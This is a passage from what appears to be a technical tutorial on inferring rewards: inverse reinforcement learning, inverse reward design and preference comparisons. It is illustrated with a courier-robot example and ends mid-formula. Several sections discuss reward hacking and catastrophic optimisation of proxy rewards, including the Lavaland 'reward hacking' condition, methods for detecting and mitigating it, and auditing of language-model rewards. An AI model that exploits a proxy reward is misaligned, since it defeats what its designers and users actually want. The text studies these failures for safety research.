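If the demonstrators brake hard less often than the current weights predict, the weight on hard braking falls. The weights stop changing when the model's average for each feature matches the demonstrators'. If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, a machine that follows the model then earns the same average reward as the demonstrators, whatever the true weights are. In an environment without randomness, the likelihood has no lesser local maxima where the search could get stuck.

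Most of the computation goes into the expected features, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length and they can't all be listed. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end, computing for each state the summed scores of all the ways to continue. This is ordinary planning with a sum in place of the usual maximum. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. A second pass, forwards from the start, uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state, and from those the expected features. Every change in the weights changes the probabilities of all trajectories, so both passes must be repeated at each step of gradient ascent.

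In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven. The better of two versions of the action model matched 77.7 per cent, and predicting the fastest route matched 72.4 per cent. Learning the drivers' preferences improved predictions much more here than the choice between the two models of noise did.

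### Three deliveries

Suppose the courier's owner makes three deliveries, two along path B and one along path A. Reward is still measured in minutes, so the only unknown is −g, the weight on lawns crossed. The owner crossed one lawn in three trips, an average of 1/3 of a lawn per trip.

Start from g = 2. The two paths tie, so the model expects half a lawn per trip. Observed minus expected is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, which lowers the weight on lawns and so raises g. The climb ends when the model also expects a third of a lawn per trip, or in other words when the probability of path B is 2/3:

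1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − 2))) = 2/3, which gives g = 2 + (ln 2)/β

The estimate is 2.69 if the designer assumes β = 1 and 2.35 if the designer assumes β = 2. It is lower for β = 2 because a designer who thinks the owner is careful takes the one trip across the lawn as a sign that the decision was close. As β grows without limit, the estimate falls toward 2, the same estimate the designer would get by assuming that the owner never errs.

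Even with β fixed, three deliveries are weak evidence about g. At β = 1, the owner's choices would be about 36 per cent as probable under g = 1 as under the best estimate, and 29 per cent as probable under g = 5. If the owner had taken path B all three times, there would be no best estimate without a prior over g, because raising g would always make those choices more probable.

### When outcomes are random

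In a random environment, a trajectory depends on chance as well as choice. For this case, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiply each trajectory's score by the probability of its random events. They justify this approximation by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. When the effect is large, the approximation can be very inaccurate.

Suppose a third path leads through a gate that is unlocked half the time. The trip is worth −1 if the gate is open and −9 if the robot has to turn back, so the average is −5. Path B is worth −4 for certain. At β = 1 the two gate trajectories have a combined score of 0.5 × exp(−1) + 0.5 × exp(−9), or about 0.184, against 0.018 for path B. Under the model, the owner therefore tries the gate 91 per cent of the time, although it is worse on average. This happens because the model treats the lucky outcome as something the owner can choose.

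Ziebart's causal version, from 2010, lets each choice depend only on what the person knows at the time. The action probabilities have the usual form,

P(a in state s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

but Q now satisfies

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + (γ/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′, a′))]

where s′ is the next state and the expectation is over random outcomes. The gate gets its true average of −5, and its probability falls to 27 per cent.

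The logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum used in ordinary planning, so the value of an action accounts for mistakes the person may make later. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with two train routes, one direct and the other slightly faster if the traveller misses no connection. Someone who expects to make mistakes sometimes may well take the direct train. Ramachandran and Amir's model, by contrast, values each action as if the person would act perfectly afterwards.

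### What unlimited demonstrations would settle

More deliveries would narrow the estimate of g, but no amount of data of the same kind would remove all uncertainty about a reward. Identifiability concerns which rewards would still fit if the human model were exactly right and the designer had seen enough demonstrations to know the person's policy in full.

One ambiguity is the scale of the reward, which the designer cannot infer from demonstrations without knowing β. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the ambiguity matters only if the designer wants to add the inferred reward to another one, such as the cost of electricity.

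Another is potential-based shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′. With γ = 1, for example, the courier robot might gain 5 reward on entering the main street and lose 5 on leaving. Along any route these changes cancel, except for an amount fixed by the starting point. Skalse and Abate recall a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities.

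The remaining ambiguity is in how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. Suppose crossing a lawn leaves a mark half the time. One candidate reward is −6 for a mark and 0 for no mark, and another is −3 either way. The average reward for crossing is −3 under both, so they predict the same behaviour, including the same rate of mistakes. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution. They prove that, for a known β, shaping and redistribution together account for all the ambiguity in both the action-by-action model and the causal model.

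An expert who never errs reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes does. In the courier example, a perfect owner who always takes path B shows only that g is at least 2, while how often a noisy owner errs shows how much better path B is. Skalse and Abate show that, except in the simplest environments, optimal behaviour does not generally determine how the person would rank suboptimal policies.

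Shaping and redistribution do no harm while the robot stays in the environment where the demonstrations took place, because every remaining candidate ranks all policies the same way there. In a new environment, the rankings can differ. Suppose the robot moves to a drier town, where crossing a lawn leaves a mark only one time in ten. The expected penalty for crossing is then 0.6 under the first candidate but still 3 under the second. Crossing saves two minutes, so the robot would cross under the first and go round under the second. More demonstrations in the original town could not have shown which candidate was right.

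Skalse and Abate prove that the disagreement can be as large as their measure of distance between rewards allows, even if the transition probabilities change only slightly. Suppose a more extreme candidate assigns +1,000 to a mark and −1,006 to no mark. Crossing is still worth −3 on average when the chance of a mark is 50 per cent, but at 51 per cent it is worth about +17, and the robot would seek out lawns. Almost any sensible prior would dismiss such an absurd candidate. Choosing between the two moderate candidates is a more realistic difficulty, since a prior might reasonably favour either.

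Shaping remains harmless when the transition probabilities change, but it becomes harmful when the discount factor changes. The shaping rewards for entering and leaving a state cancel only under the original discount factor. Under a different one, part of each state's potential remains and acts as a real reward for going there.

Demonstrations from several environments can remove some of this ambiguity. For the causal model, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proved in 2021 that a reward can be recovered up to a constant if demonstrators pursue it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Skalse and Abate point out that this result assumes the reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state.

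The courier example shows the benefit. From the owner's 2-to-1 preference for path B in the first town, the designer can infer only that β(g − 2) = ln 2. In the second town, the way round takes 7 minutes and the short way is better by 5 − g. If, over many trips, the owner keeps to the 2-to-1 ratio in the first town and crosses the lawn four times out of five in the second, then β(5 − g) = ln 4, and the two equations give β ≈ 0.69 and g = 3. This solution depends on the designer's assumptions that only minutes and lawns matter and that the owner is equally careful in both towns.

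### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

Researchers have recently applied IRL to language models, treating the model as the expert to infer from its answers the reward that its training favoured. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), who use a Bayesian method in *The Alignment Auditor*, credit Joselowitz and colleagues with uncovering inconsistent preferences in this way, but object that such work has usually produced a single reward without measuring the ambiguity.

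The Alignment Auditor treats a prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, so no planning is involved. The reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model's internal representation of the text. Bou and colleagues work with pairs of answers because summing over every possible answer would be infeasible. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and one from the same model before that training. They assume that the trained model's answer is preferred, and use the Bradley-Terry model to allow for exceptions. They start with a bell-shaped prior over the weights, centred on zero, and compute an approximate posterior that treats the weights as independent.

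Bou and colleagues trained the expert models themselves, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so that they could check the inferred reward against a known one. The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The inferred reward ranked the trained model's answer above the untrained model's in 75 per cent of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and in 77 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model. A perfect score was unlikely because the untrained models often gave harmless answers too. On a second task, where the hidden reward scored helpfulness, the figure was about 73 per cent for both models.

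Bou and colleagues narrow the posterior by splitting the data into five rounds and using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the posterior's spread by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the range of plausible weights shrinks. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after the sequential procedure, while accuracy on pairs stayed at about 75 per cent. They interpret the drop as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity.

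That interpretation needs care. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the same data arrive all at once or in five batches, so if both runs used the same pairs, the difference comes from the approximation. The log-determinant also sums contributions from every weight, so if there is one weight for each of the 2,048 dimensions of that model's hidden states, the fall means the typical weight's variance dropped by about 29 per cent. And no number of pairs can determine a combination of weights on which the paired answers never differ, an ambiguity that matters when the reward is used in a new setting.

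Bou and colleagues also used the posterior to detect answers affected by irrelevant keywords, which they had inserted into some prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and an answer's distance from the training data. But when the reward is a weighted sum of standardised features with independent weights, its variance grows with that distance almost by construction, so the correlation is weak evidence that high variance indicates a wrong reward.

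The most informative test was to retrain the original model with the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, its answers were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as in training with the real classifier. The prompts were new but came from the same collection, so the experiment shows that the reward worked in the setting where Bou and colleagues inferred it. The reward has yet to be tested on a different kind of prompt, where the identifiability results give no guarantee.

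## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function usually has certain situations in mind and checks that the reward works in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. Her reward produces sensible behaviour on every map of grass and dirt that she considers. None of those maps contains lava, so she never thinks about it, and a robot that maximises her reward may later drive through it.

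Inverse reward design (IRD) treats Alice's reward as a proxy and infers the true reward from it. Her proxy is good evidence of how she wants the robot to behave on grass and dirt, but no evidence about lava, whatever number her formula gives it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with conversation. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, the robot in IRD works out which true reward would have made the designer choose this proxy over others, given the environment the designer had in mind.

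### The designer's problem and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from Singh and colleagues' reward design problem, which has four parts: the true reward, a training environment, the set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and an agent model that gives the probability of each trajectory when a robot optimises a given proxy in that environment. The designer wants the proxy that leads to the behaviour scoring highest under the true reward. Singh and colleagues had shown that a robot with limited abilities may do better with a reward that differs from the true one. In IRD, the designer's abilities are limited instead, so the proxy may differ from the true reward by mistake.

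The inverse problem takes the proxy, the training environment, the set of possible proxies and the agent model as given, and asks for the true reward. It needs a human model, just as IRL does, except that the human response is now a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the true weights and w̃ the proxy's weights, and let φ̃ be the average features of the trajectories that a robot optimising w̃ would follow in training. Then

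P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Z̃(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ̃′), summed over every proxy w̃′ the designer could have written

φ̃′ stands for the features that the proxy w̃′ would produce. The formula is the noisy-rational model with proxies as the options, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. A proxy's weights affect its probability only through the behaviour they produce, so two proxies that lead to the same training behaviour are equally likely and count as the same evidence.

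In the courier example, suppose the true g is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the designer can write either number into the proxy. Writing 1 would send the robot along path A, across the lawn, and writing 3 would send it along path B, round the lawn. The designer writes 3, which selects path B, as the owner did in person, so at β = 1 it also raises the posterior probability of g = 3 from 0.50 to 0.73.

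The result depends on which other proxies the designer could have written. If the options were 1, 3 and 30, two of the three would lead to path B, and the posterior would rise only to 0.67. The ten nearly identical ways to cross a lawn caused the same problem earlier, because the noisy-rational model counts near-duplicates as separate options. Anyone who applies the method has to assume a list of possible proxies, because nobody observes the full list.

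### Why the posterior is hard to compute

The posterior's own normalising constant causes little difficulty because it cancels in the ratios that samplers such as PolicyWalk use, but Z̃(w) changes with the candidate w and so remains. For continuous weights, Z̃(w) is an integral over infinitely many proxies, and evaluating the integrand at just one of them means solving a planning problem to find out how a robot would behave. Statisticians call a posterior with this second intractable constant doubly intractable.

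The inference fails without Z̃(w), because the numerator alone favours any candidate that gives high reward to the training behaviour, even one that gives high reward to everything. Dividing by Z̃(w), which measures how well the designer could have done with other proxies, corrects for this.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws N random proxies, plans with each of them in the training environment, and records the resulting features φ₁ to φ_N. It then uses

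Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ)

where φ_w are the features that result from optimising the candidate w itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added this term because it helped in practice. A likely reason is that if w were the true reward, w would also be nearly the best proxy to write. A random sample could easily miss it, and the proxy that the designer did write would then look like a better choice than it was. Anyone implementing the formula should know that the preprint prints the added term as w·φ_w, with no exponential. The conference version prints exp(w·φ_w), which still lacks the β that the likelihood calls for, though this makes no difference at β = 1.

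The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with the sum over trajectories from maximum-entropy IRL:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w·φ̃) / Z(w)]^β, with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(τ))

This is the posterior that β demonstrations with average features φ̃ would produce. The robot plans once with the proxy in the training environment, records the features, and runs IRL as though someone had demonstrated that behaviour β times. A designer who is better at writing rewards has a higher β, so the proxy counts as more demonstrations. In the courier example, the formula compares the two paths directly, so it gives 0.73 at β = 1 regardless of how many proxies lead to path B. However, it also compares φ̃ with aimless trajectories that no sensible proxy would lead to, even though a designer can only bring about behaviour that some proxy produces.

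### Lava, gold and the worst case

Suppose the courier's reward has one more term, ℓ × (lava cells crossed), where ℓ is −10, 0 or +10 with equal prior probability. Training contains no lava, so no proxy can produce a trajectory there that crosses a lava cell. The new term is therefore zero in the numerator and throughout Z̃(w), so the three values of ℓ stay equally likely.

The robot then moves to a town where a shortcut over one lava cell saves 2 minutes.

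| ℓ | Advantage of the shortcut over going round |
|---|---|
| −10 | −8 |
| 0 | 2 |
| +10 | 12 |

The average advantage is 2, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. It plans with the mean weights, and the mean of ℓ is 0, so it behaves just as it would if it skipped the inference and optimised a proxy with no lava term. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −8 with 0 and goes round the lava.

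The robot would also go around the unfamiliar cell if it held a pot of gold worth +10, because the posterior would be exactly the same. It would then give up 12 minutes' worth of reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They expect that avoiding it will require asking the designer follow-up questions, an approach now called active IRD.

A less obvious drawback is that the method ignores deliberate warnings about things absent from the training environment. Suppose the designer did think of lava and wrote −10 for it, but the training environment had none. The −10 has no effect on behaviour in training, so the posterior still gives each value of ℓ a probability of one third. The warning affects the posterior only if the training environment includes a map with lava. IRD therefore needs an accurate record of the situations the designer had in mind, which may include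 some that nobody tested.

Planners can be cautious without assuming the worst. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and knows the reward of every tile on a small map except one. The prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. If the robot plans with the posterior mean, cutting across the tile is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2, so it cuts across. If it subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, cutting across is worth only 2.7, so it goes round.

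The number of standard deviations a planner subtracts determines how large a benefit must be to outweigh the uncertainty. In the courier example, the standard deviation of ℓ is about 8.2. If the shortcut saved 9 minutes, a worst-case planner would still refuse it, since 9 − 10 is negative, but a planner that subtracted one standard deviation would take it, since 9 − 8.2 is positive.

### What to measure the worst case from

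In practice, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a limited number of candidate rewards from the posterior and look for the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across them. The planner can find the worst candidate for the trajectory as a whole or separately at each step. Suppose one candidate gives +10 to lava and −10 to ice, and another gives the reverse. A path over one cell of each totals 0 under both candidates, so a planner that evaluates whole trajectories does not penalize it, while one that uses the worst candidate at each step scores it −20.

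The step-by-step version was substantially more robust in their tests, and they suggest this is because the sample of candidates is small. The step-by-step planner needs a candidate in which lava is bad and a candidate in which ice is bad, but they can be different candidates. The other planner needs a single candidate in which every kind of terrain is bad, which a small sample may not contain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because only differences in reward are meaningful. For example, a planner might compare two routes, one along a canal and one over a hill, under two candidate rewards.

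| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Hill | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Canal, measured from hill | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Hill, measured from hill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original numbers, the canal has the better worst case. Subtracting the hill's reward from both routes leaves their difference under each candidate unchanged, but now the hill has the better worst case. The hill always scores 0, so it seems to carry no risk, and all the uncertainty is in the canal's score. Such shifts don't affect the posterior or a planner that maximises expected reward, but they do change what a worst-case planner chooses. Because a feature's zero point is usually arbitrary, the designer has to choose it deliberately.

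Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. If the starting state counts as zero under every candidate reward, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average features from training count as zero, the robot falls back on behaving much as it would have in training. The third option subtracts log Z(w) from each candidate's score, which turns the score into the log-probability of the trajectory. The planner then looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate. The training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

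### The Lavaland experiments

The 2017 tests had four conditions and used simulated grids called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions and should reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava.

| Condition | What the proxy reward uses | What goes wrong with lava |
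|---|---|---|
| Side effect | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | The weight on lava never mattered in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | One sensor registers lava as target, the other as grass |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers describing each cell | The proxy gives it an arbitrary reward |
| Classifier features | The output of a classifier for grass, dirt and target | The classifier gives it a familiar label |

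The side-effect and reward-hacking conditions used randomly chosen proxies. In the other two conditions, the designer wanted to give +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. For raw observations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains. For classifier features, they applied those three reward values to the classifier's labels. Neither case had a feature for lava, but the robot could still avoid it because many weightings of the 50 numbers produce the same behaviour on grass and dirt, and some of them penalise lava heavily.

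Robots that combined IRD with worst-case planning entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the proxy literally. This held in both the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions and with both approximations of the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the shares in a bar chart without exact figures. The results were much the same with raw observations, but the task with classifier features was much harder for every method. A literal robot had a fair chance of meeting at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as target. The IRD robot had to find a reward that matched the behaviour before it could work out how uncertain that reward was. This was difficult because its candidate rewards were linear in the raw observations, while the behaviour came from planning on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those observations.

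These results show that the inference can produce the right kind of uncertainty, but they give little information about how much the resulting caution hurts the robot's performance on its task. A robot that never moved would score perfectly because it would enter no lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose the step-by-step planner and its reference point using a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking features, so the planner had an advantage in those two conditions.

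Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits of their work. The rewards are linear, and IRD can't work well unless some candidate comes close to the true reward. If the map described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would come close. Planning is a bottleneck because the inference has to solve planning problems explicitly. The error model treats a designer's mistakes as independent noise, but a real designer might make the same kind of mistake every time. No people took part in the experiments, so they did not test whether designers err in the way the likelihood assumes.

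### A separate proxy for each environment

People did take part in a follow-up study. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, address a practical annoyance. A designer usually needs one reward that works in many environments, and changing a weight to correct the robot's behaviour in one of them often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and leave it to the inference to combine them. If the designer writes each proxy without regard to the others, the likelihoods multiply:

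P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, environment 1) × … × P(w̃_N | w, environment N)

In the courier example, going round the lawn takes 2 extra minutes in the first town and 5 in the second. An owner with g = 3 wants the robot to go round in the first town and cross the lawn in the second. Any proxy with g above 2 works in the first town, and any proxy with g below 5 works in the second. If the designer writes 30 for the first town and 1 for the second, both numbers are far from 3, but each produces the right behaviour in its own town. Averaging them would give 15.5, which would wrongly send the robot round the lawn in the second town.

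The inference uses only the behaviour. Suppose the true g is 1, 3 or 6 with equal prior probability, β is 1, and in each town the designer had one proxy available for each path. The posterior probabilities are then 0.23, 0.55 and 0.23. The posterior mean of g is about 3.2, which gives the right behaviour in both towns. Ratner and colleagues plan with this mean rather than for the worst case because they want to make rewards easier to write, not to guard against unfamiliar terrain.

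They ran two main user studies in 2018 with participants recruited online. In one, 30 people used sliders to set reward weights for five grid worlds, either one world at a time or all at once. In the other, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move near a person, a vase and a table. Averaged over both studies, writing a separate proxy reward for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time than writing one for all of them, and participants rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8 per cent less regret, meaning reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in environments participants had not seen.

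Part of that gain might have come from treating the reward as evidence rather than from dividing up the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the single rewards that people wrote for all environments at once. This lowered regret in the grid worlds, but separate proxies still did significantly better in both studies.

Further experiments varied the grid worlds. Separate proxies had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant terrains. The two methods were about equal when every environment contained all five, because even with separate proxies the designer had to balance all of them each time. They were also about equal with only two terrains per environment, where the trade-offs are trivial. Regret was lower with separate proxies whether there were three, five, seven or nine environments, but the time saved was significant only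 with five.

Ratner and colleagues showed participants the correct trajectory and asked for a reward that would produce it, because they needed a known true reward to compare the result with. The studies therefore test how well people translate a known behaviour into weights, not how well they decide what they want. A designer with the wrong behaviour in mind would mislead the inference in a way these studies could not detect.

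### How much a fixed proxy would have to contain

Theorists have recently questioned whether a highly capable system can safely maximise any reward that a designer fixes in advance. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and ask how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain.

They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot that acts on a randomly initialised neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly initialised reward would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V† somewhere between these two. Their main theorem says that a proxy which stays above the threshold must contain at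 least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an unrelated one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are.

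The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Any single outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify roughly 1/p safe outcomes to make it likely that at least one is available.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the numbers. With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two trajectories gives at most one bit, so this would take millions of comparisons, which is a lot but possible. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for an agent that maintains software, by estimating that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and multiplying this by millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on the information needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. D reaches a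 terabyte only if V̄ + σ̄/2 is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, so their estimate amounts to assuming that safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward gives no information about any other's. IRD assumes nearly the opposite, that a few feature weights determine the reward of every trajectory. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the independence assumption by grouping outcomes into known clusters whose members all have the same reward. They argue that this helps little if the outcomes in a cluster tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Rewards are still independent between clusters, which rules out the gradual generalisation that features allow.

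If the assumptions hold, inferring a posterior from the proxy does not avoid the problem. Marklund and colleagues first prove their result for proxies that equal the average of the true reward given the available information, which is what a planner that uses the posterior mean maximises. Worst-case planning may not avoid it either, because it scores each trajectory by the lowest reward that any candidate gives it, and if the designer fixes those scores in advance, they form a proxy like any other. The Lavaland robot is protected by knowing that behaviour resembling its training is acceptable, but independent rewards rule out such knowledge.

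Marklund and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to limit how hard the agent optimises. They prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the uninformed baseline if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to its original behaviour, though the theorem does not give the size of the improvement. The second is to keep updating the proxy while the agent acts, for instance by letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped for something similar from follow-up questions.

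### Proxies for language models, and proxies written by them

The distinction between proxy and true reward is now used well outside robotics. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies it to a user's prompt, which conveys only part of what the user intends. A system can follow the prompt exactly and still get the job wrong, because the user may not have stated every requirement or mentioned the options they rejected.

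Several methods make a system cautious where its proxy may be unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deals with language models that generate N answers and return the one with the highest score from a learned reward model. It replaces the score with

score − λ × uncertainty

so that an answer with a high but doubtful score can lose to a safer one. This has the same form as subtracting standard deviations from the value of a path over an unknown tile. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) counts both hand-written and learned rewards as proxies, and reduces the effect of training updates where the proxy is likely to be wrong. The linear form that limited IRD in 2017 also remains common, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes.

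Language models also write reward functions as code from a task description. Work on these systems mostly treats the reward as a product to improve, not as evidence about what someone wants. *RDA* (2026) defines reward design as finding the reward that maximises a score for how well the resulting behaviour satisfies an instruction. The definition includes no true reward to infer and no probability distribution over rewards.

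Some of this work measures a different kind of uncertainty. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, ask a language model for several reward functions and break each into components, such as a term for speed or for stability. A component's uncertainty is one minus the share of samples that contain a near-identical component. Yang and colleagues use these scores to discard duplicates before running compute-intensive simulations and to decide how much effort to put into tuning each reward. On 35 simulated robot tasks, they report better rewards with less computation than earlier methods. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, scores components by the similarity of their code and meaning, tunes each component's weight separately, and sums the components into one final reward. In both systems, a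 robot then optimises the finished reward literally.

Agreement between sampled reward functions can't replace a posterior over the true reward. Suppose a language model writes ten reward functions for a delivery robot and none mentions lava. If we measure uncertainty by how much the samples disagree, we find none, but inverse reward design would leave the reward for lava undetermined. Running more simulations of the original task would not expose this gap if the task contains no lava.

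IRD could in principle take such a reward as its input, since the simulator used to tune the reward can serve as the training environment. The likelihood would then have to describe the mistakes of a language model and a tuning procedure rather than a human designer's. If several models leave out the same thing, their rewards are not independent evidence, and multiplying the likelihoods as Ratner and colleagues do would make the posterior too confident.

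## Inferring a reward from comparisons

Inverse reward design and inverse reinforcement learning require someone to write a reward or demonstrate the task, respectively. Many people can do neither but can still tell which of two attempts is better. In robotics, the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that people find it hard to control a simulated robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape, or to judge its individual actions. For language models, Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity rarely have one correct answer that someone could write as a demonstration.

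A person could also score each attempt, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people compare more consistently than they score. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better than scores even when a program computed both exactly from the true reward, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari games, where the rewards were cut down to a common size, neither was consistently better.

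### What one answer is worth

A choice between A and B has two possible outcomes, so it can remove at most one bit of uncertainty, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. It usually removes much less. In the courier example, a designer who thinks that g is equally likely to be 1 or 3 starts with one bit of uncertainty. At β = 1, the owner's choice between the two paths raises the probability of one value from 0.5 to 0.73. This leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty, so the choice removed 0.16 bits. A demonstration can remove more because the person chooses from many more options, but comparisons are quick. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over each one.

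An answer is also informative only about what differs between the two options. If each route crosses one lawn, the designer learns nothing about g from the owner's choice, however often they repeat the question.

Some designers get more information from each question by asking how much better the preferred option is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) model replies such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" by dividing the range of possible reward differences into intervals, one for each reply. They learn the cut-off points along with the reward. On new data, their models predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85 per cent of the time.

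### The likelihood and the loss

Suppose a person has made n comparisons, and let Aᵢ be the trajectory they preferred in comparison i and Bᵢ the one they rejected. With β absorbed into the reward, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(D | R) = σ(R(A₁) − R(B₁)) × … × σ(R(Aₙ) − R(Bₙ))

where σ is the logistic function. Multiplying the terms assumes that, given the reward, one answer has no influence on the next. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, known as the cross-entropy loss:

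loss(R) = −Σ log σ(R(Aᵢ) − R(Bᵢ))

A lower loss means the reward predicts the answers better. A reward that is the same for all trajectories gives every answer a probability of one half and has a loss of 0.69 per answer.

Suppose the courier's owner says the robot should go round the lawn in the town where this takes 2 extra minutes and cross it in the town where going round takes 5. At β = 1, the two answers have probabilities σ(g − 2) and σ(5 − g). Their product is largest at g = 3.5, where the loss is 0.20 per answer.

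If only one or a few weights are unknown, a designer can compute the whole posterior. Here it would be broad, because the two answers are still 40 per cent as probable at g = 1 as at g = 3.5. The designer can instead keep only the reward with the lowest loss. Liu and colleagues observe that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, finding the lowest-loss reward is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. If the reward is a neural network with millions of parameters, gradient descent is used to search for a low loss. It usually produces one network and doesn't show which other rewards would have fitted about as well.

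Each step of that search raises the reward of the preferred trajectory and lowers the reward of the other, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the opposite answer. The network therefore changes most in response to answers to which it assigned a low probability, and some of those answers are mistakes.

### Clips of robots and video games

Earlier work on learning from comparisons had mostly used small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network that computes a reward for each step from the agent's observations and actions. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent trained by reinforcement learning on the network's current rewards, the system sent pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour to a person to compare, and supervised learning refitted the network to the answers collected so far. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and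 its reward was the sum of the rewards for its steps. The person could also declare a tie, which counted as half a preference for each clip, or say that they could not compare the clips, in which case the pair was discarded.

They changed the likelihood in one respect, by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time:

P(A over B) = 0.9 × σ(R(A) − R(B)) + 0.05

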